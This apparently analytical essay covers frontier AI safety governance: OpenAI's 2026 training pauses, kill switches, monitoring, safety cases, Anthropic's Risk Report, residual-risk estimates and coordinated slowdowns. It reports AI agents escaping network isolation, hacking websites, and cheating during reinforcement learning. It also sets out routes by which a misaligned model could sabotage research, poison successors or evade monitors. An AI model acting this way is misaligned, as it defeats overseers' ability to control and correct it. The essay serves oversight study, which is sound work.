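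On September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced its stronger isolation, an agent in training reached the internet through a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The incident was far less serious than the July attack, but OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added blocks at two independent layers. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

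On October 23, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. This is the closest thing to a public restart date for the large run OpenAI had held back since the summer, but the announcement was about frontier training in general and doesn't establish when that run began.

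The two pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can interrupt its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals, but weaker evidence about what it would do if the necessary safeguards took a year to build. OpenAI also decided for itself when the evidence was good enough to resume.

### How long it takes to stop a model

The September escape tested OpenAI's new response process as well as its isolation. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Staff are supposed to clear a serious alert within half an hour. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says the company's kill switch failed.

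In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system that can halt any model running in the company's research clusters within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into their own program. The delay occurs because the servers briefly store their permission to keep running a model. OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

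If Control Room fails, the models stop too. This is the right design for a safety system, because a model that managed to disable Control Room would also halt its own work. The drawback is that an ordinary fault can interrupt research across the company.

Suppose 1,000 agents each take one action every ten seconds. The table shows how many actions they could take during each part of the response.

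| Time | What it covers | Actions by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | Stopping the models after a decision | 3,500 |
| 30 minutes | Clearing a serious alert or pausing the activity | 180,000 |
| 1 hour | Raising the alert, then clearing it or pausing | 360,000 |
| 2.5 hours | The delay in September | 900,000 |

A faster shutdown switch helps if the old one didn't work. Once the switch works, nearly all the remaining delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Automatic shutdown removes most of that delay, and OpenAI now uses it when its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI wants to extend it to other severe cases. False alarms make that harder, because researchers will soon ask for exemptions if the system halts expensive research several times a day for no reason.

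### When employees start using the model

OpenAI lets its employees use a model for real work before releasing it. The company learns how the model behaves outside artificial tests, but this use also takes the model out of isolation, which OpenAI's November document calls a major change in risk.

| | Research | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI uses the model | Training, tests and experiments in isolated environments | Employees' everyday work |
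| What the model can reach | Offline systems with restricted permissions | The internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and internal infrastructure |
| What OpenAI mainly relies on | Isolation and monitoring | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |

OpenAI requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' past work with Codex, the company's programming tool, to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes out its intention to cheat first.

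The same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons then apply to employees as to customers. Employees who use Codex must normally also run a program that examines risky actions and refers them back to the user. OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models at this stage and looks especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI analyse them for worrying behaviour by people as well as models. In the Hugging Face incident, different people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July, but nobody connected them. A complete set of records would make such connections easier to find. It would also help against a model that spreads sabotage over many small, harmless-looking changes. However, a model able to sabotage the company's research might also interfere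 with the records or with the AI that reads them, so Anthropic would need to protect the records from the models it is checking.

Google DeepMind ties its main rule for internal use to its capability thresholds. It already reviewed the safety case for a model that had reached a critical threshold before releasing it to the public. In 2025, it extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research, since such a model could do harm without leaving the company. The rule concentrates effort where the danger is greatest and, unlike monitoring or record-keeping, requires a safety argument in advance. But it depends on the company recognising that a model has crossed the threshold. It also might not have covered OpenAI's research model, which caused its damage in a test, before any large deployment.

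The three approaches work well together, and a developer can adopt all of them without waiting for anyone else. Google's review comes before internal use begins, OpenAI's monitoring can interrupt a model while it is misbehaving, and Anthropic's records could expose problems that everyone missed at the time. OpenAI has published the most about how its safeguards work and how long they take, partly because it had a serious failure to explain.

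### How far to trust the monitors

A monitor can read what a model writes or measure its internal activity. The chain of thought is easy to understand, and during the Hugging Face incident some agents wrote that they were probably doing something unauthorised. Measuring internal activity could also catch a model that doesn't write its plans down, if researchers knew how to interpret the measurements.

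Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks. In the team's "Interpretability team priorities update" of December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in its working systems, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

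OpenAI's first stage also reads internal activity, but only to select what deserves a closer look, which is a reasonable use of an imperfect tool. A false alarm there does little harm, but a miss is more serious because the later stages may never examine the activity.

In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI responded that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Broader coverage addresses the most basic problem, that a monitor can't detect anything in runs it doesn't cover. OpenAI will still need repeated outside tests to measure how many dangerous actions the monitor would miss in the runs it does cover.

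### Is a model safer if it stays inside?

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe.

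The strongest reason to keep a model inside the company is to prevent misuse. A few thousand employees are easier to vet than hundreds of millions of customers, and criminals can't simply sign up for access. The company can monitor every conversation without worrying about customers' privacy, and it can turn the model off without breaking anyone else's software. Giving a model to a small group of trained staff is better for the public than releasing it with safeguards that fail.

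The risk of losing control of a model may be greater inside the company than outside it. Employees are likely to give a model more access to the company's code, computers and research than any customer could. The most worrying scenario in Anthropic's policy, in which a model secretly shapes its successor, takes place entirely inside a company. Using a model to speed up AI research could also produce a more dangerous model sooner, while outsiders know little about either.

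Release also exposes problems that a developer's tests miss. OpenAI made this argument in July, when it said developers need to follow pre-release tests with limited, monitored use and be able to withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But use by employees can expose some of these problems too, so this is a better argument for expanding access slowly than for selling a model that the company doesn't trust.

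Much of the disagreement comes from the word "internal", which can describe a model in daily use by thousands of agents or one that nobody is running. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model responsible. This protects against both misuse and loss of control as long as the weights stay secure and nobody restarts the model, but the company gives up the research the model could have done. A developer that doesn't release its strongest model but uses it to develop the next one removes the risk of customers misusing it, but may increase the risk that the model itself causes harm.

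## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

None of the safeguards described so far works every time. A developer that wants to go ahead has to decide whether it can accept the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

For each way a catastrophe could happen, a developer's staff list the safeguards that should prevent it, test how often those safeguards fail, and estimate how much harm could still occur. Someone senior then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers have published a lot about their tests but much less about how they make this judgement.

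### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is the most thorough way to set out the reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. The context matters because a model may be safe enough behind filters but not if its developer publishes the weights. The table shows an invented safety case for selling access to a model that could help the biology graduate from the earlier examples.

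| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the developer wants to show | Selling access to this model for six months will not significantly raise the chance that someone with basic training causes a biological catastrophe |
| Argument | Why the evidence supports the claim | Such a person needs many detailed answers. The filters block nearly all of them, and the company would fix a universal jailbreak before anyone could finish the work |
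| Evidence | Test results and records | A bug bounty, tests against known jailbreaks, and the time the company took to fix earlier ones |
| Assumptions | What has to be true, though the developer has not shown it | All traffic passes through the filters, and real attackers are no more skilled than the bounty's participants |
| Rebuttals | Reasons the claim might be false, with the developer's answers | A patient group could keep a jailbreak secret for months. The company answers that it also searches past conversations for signs of weapons work |

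A critic can then challenge one part at a time. The assumptions deserve the most suspicion, because a company can test its filters thoroughly without ever checking whether all its traffic passes through them.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic mistakenly left its classifiers for biological weapons off for all traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors help to train its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without these classifiers. Even if the bounty results from those months were accurate, they did not cover these conversations. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is.

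### Why the method is harder to use for AI

British nuclear operators must have a safety case for every stage of a plant's life, from construction to dismantling. Air traffic control organisations often write one before they introduce a new system. Engineers in these industries can often quantify the risk. If a plant has two cooling pumps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. Engineers know the failure rate of a single pump because they have run many such pumps for years. They can check whether the failures are independent by looking for anything that would make both pumps fail together, such as a shared power supply.

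Even there, a safety case can give false comfort. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had failed to identify the fire risk from fuel leaking near a hot-air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had set out to document its safety when they should have been looking for dangers.

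AI developers have the same temptation and much worse data. They replace their models every few months, so they never build up decades of experience with one design. OpenAI says new kinds of complexity emerge at each new level of capability, so a good record with the last model may not carry over to the next. Unlike a plant's pumps, jailbreakers actively search for weaknesses in filters, and a misaligned model might interfere with the tests meant to show it is safe.

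Some of the best evidence about a model's risk arrives only after the decision to release it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was unlikely to commit catastrophic sabotage, it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it called several of the supporting claims weak. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't use that evidence to justify the release that produces it, although a small trial with close monitoring can provide some of it earlier.

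Developers can still gain a lot from an incomplete safety case, because writing one shows them where they are relying only on assumptions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies start by setting up ways to produce and review safety cases. It also suggests that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future rules.

### Three companies' procedures

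Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each require a written argument, but at different moments.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company writes it | When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, before certain deployments | Every three to six months | Before starting or continuing frontier reinforcement learning |
| What it has to show | The safeguards reduce the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level | How much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it | The run has adequate alignment training, isolation and monitoring |
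| Who challenges it | The framework does not specify | Staff, and in some cases outside reviewers | Someone from another team, in a written dissent |
| Who decides | "The appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leaders, each with a veto |

Google prepares a residual risk assessment for any model that reaches a Tracked or Critical level, and adds a safety case only at the Critical levels. For misuse, it requires this only before outsiders get the model, but its rule for AI research also covers some internal use. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. It doesn't explain how much each factor counts.

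Anthropic writes Risk Reports whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards. Anthropic then estimates the absolute risk that remains from each threat, and must acknowledge a significant risk even if competitors' models pose a similar one. It also has to list safeguards that changed or lapsed since the previous report, which makes gaps like the one in the contractor traffic harder to omit. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version misleads readers.

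Anthropic often makes decisions between reports, so in each report it must review the internal deployments since the previous one and consider whether they still appear reasonable. Because this review comes after the deployments, it is a good way to learn from mistakes but can't prevent them.

OpenAI's guidelines apply earliest, starting in training. The research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident had learned to cheat during a reinforcement learning run, so training is a sensible stage at which to require an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidelines require staff to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and to track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Staff must also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do during training, evaluation and internal use. The fullest press account is 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

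Once the training team has made its case, someone from another team writes a dissent report that lists possible flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. This addresses the fault Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod work, since at least one person has the job of looking for reasons the system might be unsafe.

The documents then go to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run. That is a stronger check than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations senior leadership can reject. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and some are also responsible for its research progress. OpenAI tries to offset this by making the leader in charge of a run personally accountable for its safety case and by including safety in performance reviews.

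A safety case can also stop being true during a run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI wants to have a plan ready for pausing every run that depends on that safety case. OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice at the end of September and expected to revise them over the following weeks. There is little public evidence yet of how often a dissent changes a plan or a reviewer uses the veto.

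### Anthropic's case in August 2026

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of July 15. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that these included an internal system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The report addresses three broad threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

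The argument about misalignment shows best how Anthropic reasons. The company lists eight routes to a catastrophe, such as secretly doing poor safety research, poisoning a future model's training data, or escaping to run on outside computers. It then divides misalignment into three kinds. Some problems are already known. Others could be unknown and pervasive, affecting the model in many situations, or unknown and context-dependent, appearing only under particular conditions. For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

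risk = chance that the problem exists × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz goes through the conclusions one by one. The table puts them together.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's conclusion about the danger | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
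| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Much of this also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. In Anthropic's tests, the models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving important plans out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. Anthropic argues that a model planning serious sabotage would have to think about it many times, so monitors would probably catch it at least once.

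Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model that was good at hiding would be more likely to have a serious unnoticed problem, and its safeguards would be less likely to stop the harm. The factors in the formula can therefore all turn out worse than expected for the same reason.

The best objection to this argument is Anthropic's own record. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review after OpenAI's disclosures. Mowshowitz asks whether a company that missed this would notice sabotage. Anthropic evidently had the records, but records help little if nobody examines them in time. Its argument depends on monitors that can catch a model trying to hide, but these models went unnoticed, and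 there is no sign that they needed to be good at hiding to do so.

Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic can rule out danger in general by ruling out eight routes it thought of in advance. A better test would use routes that the safeguards' designers had not considered.

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as low, which was slightly higher than its earlier ratings. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The first full Risk Report, in February 2026, called it very low, and a later document called it very low but higher than before. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" in August, but it chose the higher rating because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This was the right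 response, because a developer that has just discovered a large oversight should also trust its other conclusions less.

The rating for automated research stayed at low, but with less confidence than before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had based its February conclusion mainly on the survey of 16 employees mentioned earlier. It is useful to survey people who use a model every day, but the answers of 16 employees can't provide strong evidence about a catastrophic risk.

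Anthropic also has to explain why the benefits justify the risks. In February, it argued that being a frontier company lets it prioritize especially beneficial uses of AI, show that safer practices are workable, and inform the public. These benefits may be real, but they would support releasing almost any model Anthropic made. It would be more useful to compare the extra benefit of releasing a particular model, or of releasing it now instead of in six months, with the extra risk. Anthropic and its customers gain directly from a release, but a catastrophe could harm people who never used the model or agreed to the risk.

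### Putting numbers on the residual risk

A rating of "low" does not tell readers whether to expect a catastrophe once in a hundred years or once in a million. A simple model of misuse shows what a company would have to know to be more exact:

expected catastrophes a year = serious attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help × share of attempts in which the safeguards fail

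Suppose there are 50 serious attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success once the attackers have the model's help, and the safeguards fail 5% of the time. The expected number of catastrophes is 50 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average. If the safeguards fail 20% of the time, the expected number rises to 0.2 a year, or one every five years. These inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out attacks that succeed without AI.

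Developers know more about how often their safeguards fail than about how many people will try to cause catastrophic harm. They can measure the failure rate by paying people to attack their filters and counting the successes. The number of attempts is harder to estimate because police and intelligence agencies know of only some past plots, and a helpful model might encourage people who would not have tried without it.

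The chance of success is the least known of the three. Nobody can run a realistic trial of a biological attack, so analysts break it into steps and estimate each one. Suppose an attack has five steps, such as obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and releasing it. If the attackers have a 50% chance at each step, they complete all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A 30% chance at each step gives about 0.24%, and a 70% chance gives about 17%. Experts could easily disagree by that much about a single step, and if they do so about all five, their final estimates differ by a factor of about 70.

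The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their original values.

| Input | Range tried | Expected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 10 to 200 | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Chance of success with the model's help | 0.24% to 17% | 0.006 to 0.42 |
| Safeguard failure rate | 5% to 20% | 0.05 to 0.2 |

The uplift trials described earlier help with only part of the middle row, because they test certain tasks rather than a whole attack.

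Multiplying averages can also make the risk look too small, because the attackers who are best at getting around a filter may also be best at the rest of the plan. Suppose 5 of the 50 attempts come from skilled teams, which defeat the safeguards 32% of the time and then succeed 11% of the time. The other 45 come from amateurs, who defeat the safeguards 2% of the time and then succeed 1% of the time. The averages are still 5% and 2%, but the expected number of catastrophes is now 0.185 a year, nearly four times as high as before. Almost all the danger comes from the skilled teams, so a developer would learn more from a few months of attacks by experts than from thousands of attempts by casual users, even if the safeguards stopped a larger share of the casual users' attempts.

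### Should policies set a numerical limit?

Other hazardous industries do use numerical targets for risk. Aviation regulators expect any single failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator expects the chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be below 1 in 100,000 a year at any site, and would like it to be below 1 in 10 million. The invented AI example, at 0.05 a year, is 5,000 times the nuclear regulator's 1 in 100,000 figure.

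AI developers' safety policies more readily quantify the size of a catastrophe than its probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes figures for deaths and damage, but the company requires only that its safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. Google uses proportionality, weighing a safeguard and its effects against the expected impact of the risk, which it describes as "balancing safety with innovation". Two companies could accept very different levels of danger under wording like this, and outsiders couldn't show that either had broken its promise.

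A numerical limit would make that disagreement visible and would be harder to reinterpret when a profitable model is ready. A rough estimate can be enough if all the plausible values fall on one side of the limit, so the usual objection, that the estimates are too uncertain, does not always rule out using one. Every result in the table above is higher than 1 in 1,000 a year, so a company with that limit would have to improve its safeguards whichever expert was right about the chance of success.

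The objections get stronger as the limit gets stricter. Suppose a developer concludes that the risk is 1 in a million a year, but there is a 1% chance that one of its main assumptions is false, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), or 100 times what the developer claims. After Anthropic's filters missed 133 million exchanges, a 1% chance of a serious mistake does not seem pessimistic. No AI developer can yet support a claim of 1 in a million, and a company that had to make one would probably adjust its guesses until they produced that figure.

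A limit for each company also doesn't settle how much risk the whole industry may create. If ten developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the total chance is about 1 in 100 a year. One company can't divide an industry-wide limit among all developers, and it could always raise a limit it had set for itself, whereas nuclear operators have to satisfy a regulator.

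For now, the case for publishing numbers is much stronger than the case for a strict limit on total risk. Alongside its rating of "low", a developer could give a range for each input, explain where the range came from, and let others recalculate the result. It could leave out details that would help an attacker, and it wouldn't need to wait for its competitors. It could also set firm limits on the parts it can measure, such as how often expert attackers defeat its filters, how long staff take to stop a dangerous run, and what share of traffic the filters cover. If Anthropic had measured filter coverage and enforced a limit on it, it would probably have found the contractor gap in days instead of eleven months.

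## When to pause, and what to do if rivals do not

A developer that can't bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level can hold its model back until it has better safeguards. The developer loses customers and perhaps its lead during the delay, while everyone shares the benefit. If a rival doesn't pause, that benefit may be small. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading American developers increasingly thought AI might soon have to slow down, but that none could risk doing so alone.

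### Two developers and one decision

Suppose two equally capable developers, A and B, each have a model whose safeguards need three more months of work. A developer that goes ahead now has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that waits has a 0.5% chance. The total risk is roughly the sum of the two developers' chances.

The numbers in this example are invented. If both developers make the same choice, each earns 10 points from its business. If only one waits, it earns 4 points and its rival earns 15. A catastrophe would hurt the developers too, so each loses 2 points for every percentage point of total risk.

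| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | Total risk 1%. A gets 8, B gets 8 | Total risk 2.5%. A gets −1, B gets 10 |
| **A goes ahead** | Total risk 2.5%. A gets 10, B gets −1 | Total risk 4%. A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by going ahead whether B waits (10 points instead of 8) or goes ahead too (2 points instead of −1). B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both go ahead and get 2 points each, although each would have got 8 if both had waited.

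But if A waits alone, total risk still falls from 4% to 2.5%. The dilemma explains why a company doesn't want to pause by itself, but it doesn't show that the public would be worse off if the company did.

### When pausing alone lowers the total risk

Anthropic claims that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, partly because responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This can be true only if one developer's pause makes its rivals more dangerous. Pausing alone lowers the total risk only if the risk from the developer that pauses falls by more than the risk from its rivals rises.

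| What happens when A pauses | A's risk | B's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| B carries on as before | 2% → 0.5% | 2% → 2% | 4% → 2.5% |
| B wins A's customers and spends the money on faster training | 2% → 0.5% | 2% → 3% | 4% → 3.5% |
| B also weakens its safeguards, since nobody is setting a better example | 2% → 0.5% | 2% → 4% | 4% → 4.5% |
| A was already much safer than B, and B speeds up slightly | 0.5% → 0.2% | 3% → 3.5% | 3.5% → 3.7% |

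Anthropic's argument is strongest for a developer that is already much safer than its rivals, because its pausing would remove little risk. The argument is weak for a developer whose own model is a large part of the danger, so a company that relies on it should show that its models are safer.

A pause could also make B less dangerous, since B would have less reason to hurry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a developer in the lead speeds up the field. If so, a leader that slows down may also slow its rivals. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

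The length of the pause matters too. OpenAI interrupted its frontier training twice in 2026 and was still among the leading developers in November. Its leaders wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A leading company can evidently survive a pause of a few weeks, but a year-long pause could set it back much further.

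### Anthropic's promise to wait

The main promise in Anthropic's early policies didn't depend on what competitors did. Under the 2025 version, if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until those safeguards were ready.

Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones. METR had suggested such an escape clause when it proposed these safety policies in 2023. METR's version would let a developer continue instead of pausing if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way to prevent them. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

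In version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic makes firm promises to delay in particular situations. Several of these involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
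| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
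| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No firm promise to delay |

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, and an April revision clarified that the policy allows it to pause in them.

The first two promises make sense given the payoff table. Anthropic will wait when it would lose little by waiting, or when its rivals are being careful too. But the last situation is the most dangerous of the four, and it may be the closest to conditions in late 2026. OpenAI's models are about as capable as Anthropic's, so Anthropic can hardly claim a clear lead. The second promise requires strong evidence about *every* relevant competitor, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

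The case for the change is serious. Anthropic's leaders thought that within about two years, models might cross the thresholds at which the 2025 policy required security against state attackers. Building that security could have meant pausing for years.

A lone pause might also fail to persuade anyone else. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer that pauses amid such uncertainty may seem to be raising a false alarm, and governments may take its next warning less seriously.

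On the other hand, a promise to pause is most useful when the company would rather not keep it. Under the 2025 policy, a finding like the one Anthropic made about automated research in November 2026 would probably have forced the company to choose between much stronger security and a pause. Anthropic was right to withdraw a promise it didn't expect to keep, but doing so also removed a rule that could have stopped it at an important moment.

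### What OpenAI and Google do about competitors

Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

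The public acknowledgement is valuable because it lets outsiders challenge the decision. The last condition is much weaker. Suppose OpenAI's filters normally stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 65% and still be more protective. If the rival then dropped to 40%, OpenAI could drop to 45%. The condition prevents OpenAI's safeguards from becoming the weakest, but allows them to fall almost to the level of the least careful developer's.

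For misuse, Google's ordinary decision about whether to release a model includes considering the abilities and safeguards of other public models. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It also says that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them.

### Small additions to a large risk

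Google's reasoning is about marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk already posed by other developers' models. This reasoning can be sound, because if a criminal can get the same help from another company, refusing such requests prevents little harm and may inconvenience many honest customers.

But every developer can reason this way while the total risk stays high. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with weak filters, and together they create a 5% chance of a biological catastrophe each year. If one company improves its filters, most attackers switch to another model, and the risk falls only to 4.9%. Each company can truthfully say that its weak filters add just 0.1 percentage points to the total risk.

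The five contributions add up to 0.5 points. But if all five companies improved their filters, attackers couldn't switch to a less protected model, and the risk might fall from 5% to 0.5%, a drop of 4.5 points. No company's calculation includes the other 4 points, because that reduction would happen only if the companies acted together. A regulator that approved each model on its marginal risk could therefore approve all five and leave nearly all the risk in place.

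The reasoning also depends on an attacker being able to replace one model with another, which is less true of loss of control. The risk that Google's model secretly sabotages Google's research adds to the risk that OpenAI's model does the same to OpenAI. Google's framework partly reflects this, since it lists other public models as a consideration in judging safeguards against misuse but not in judging those for automated research.

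A company whose model has abilities that no other model has can't argue that releasing it adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose. Once it releases the model, though, rivals can make that argument for theirs. The first release therefore does more damage than its own marginal risk suggests, because it makes later releases seem less risky.

Anthropic sets conditions on its own use of marginal risk. If it finds that the absolute risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must explain how its abilities and safeguards compare with theirs and how much the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits it expects from continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight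 body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

These conditions preserve much of METR's original idea that a company should admit when it is going ahead despite the danger. Their weakness is that Anthropic decides for itself whether the industry's risk is high, and it does not have to meet them as long as it rates that risk as low.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

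A joint pause would slow every developer, so none would have to fall behind by pausing alone. In June 2026, Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

In late July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which gathered 1,224 signatures. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that society might need a way to gain time for security and oversight. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for this.

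The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague. This wording probably helped attract signatures from people who disagree about when a slowdown would be justified, but it left the hardest questions open, including who would decide to slow down and on what evidence.

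The request is still worthwhile. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported it as preparation for future coordination. If governments start designing inspections only after a model has become dangerous, the inspections will probably be ready too late to use.

### Amodei's speed limit

In June, Amodei had already argued for government involvement, calling for mandatory testing of models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology, loss of control and automated research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he expected stricter regulation would be needed if AI grew more threatening.

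In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

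Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or dangerous behaviour by agents. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now be useful. This is a good explanation of what a slowdown is for, but it also means that developers should be able to say which safety problems they will work on during the delay.

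The September plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so Amodei said parts of it would need government support.

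In November, Amodei outlined a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

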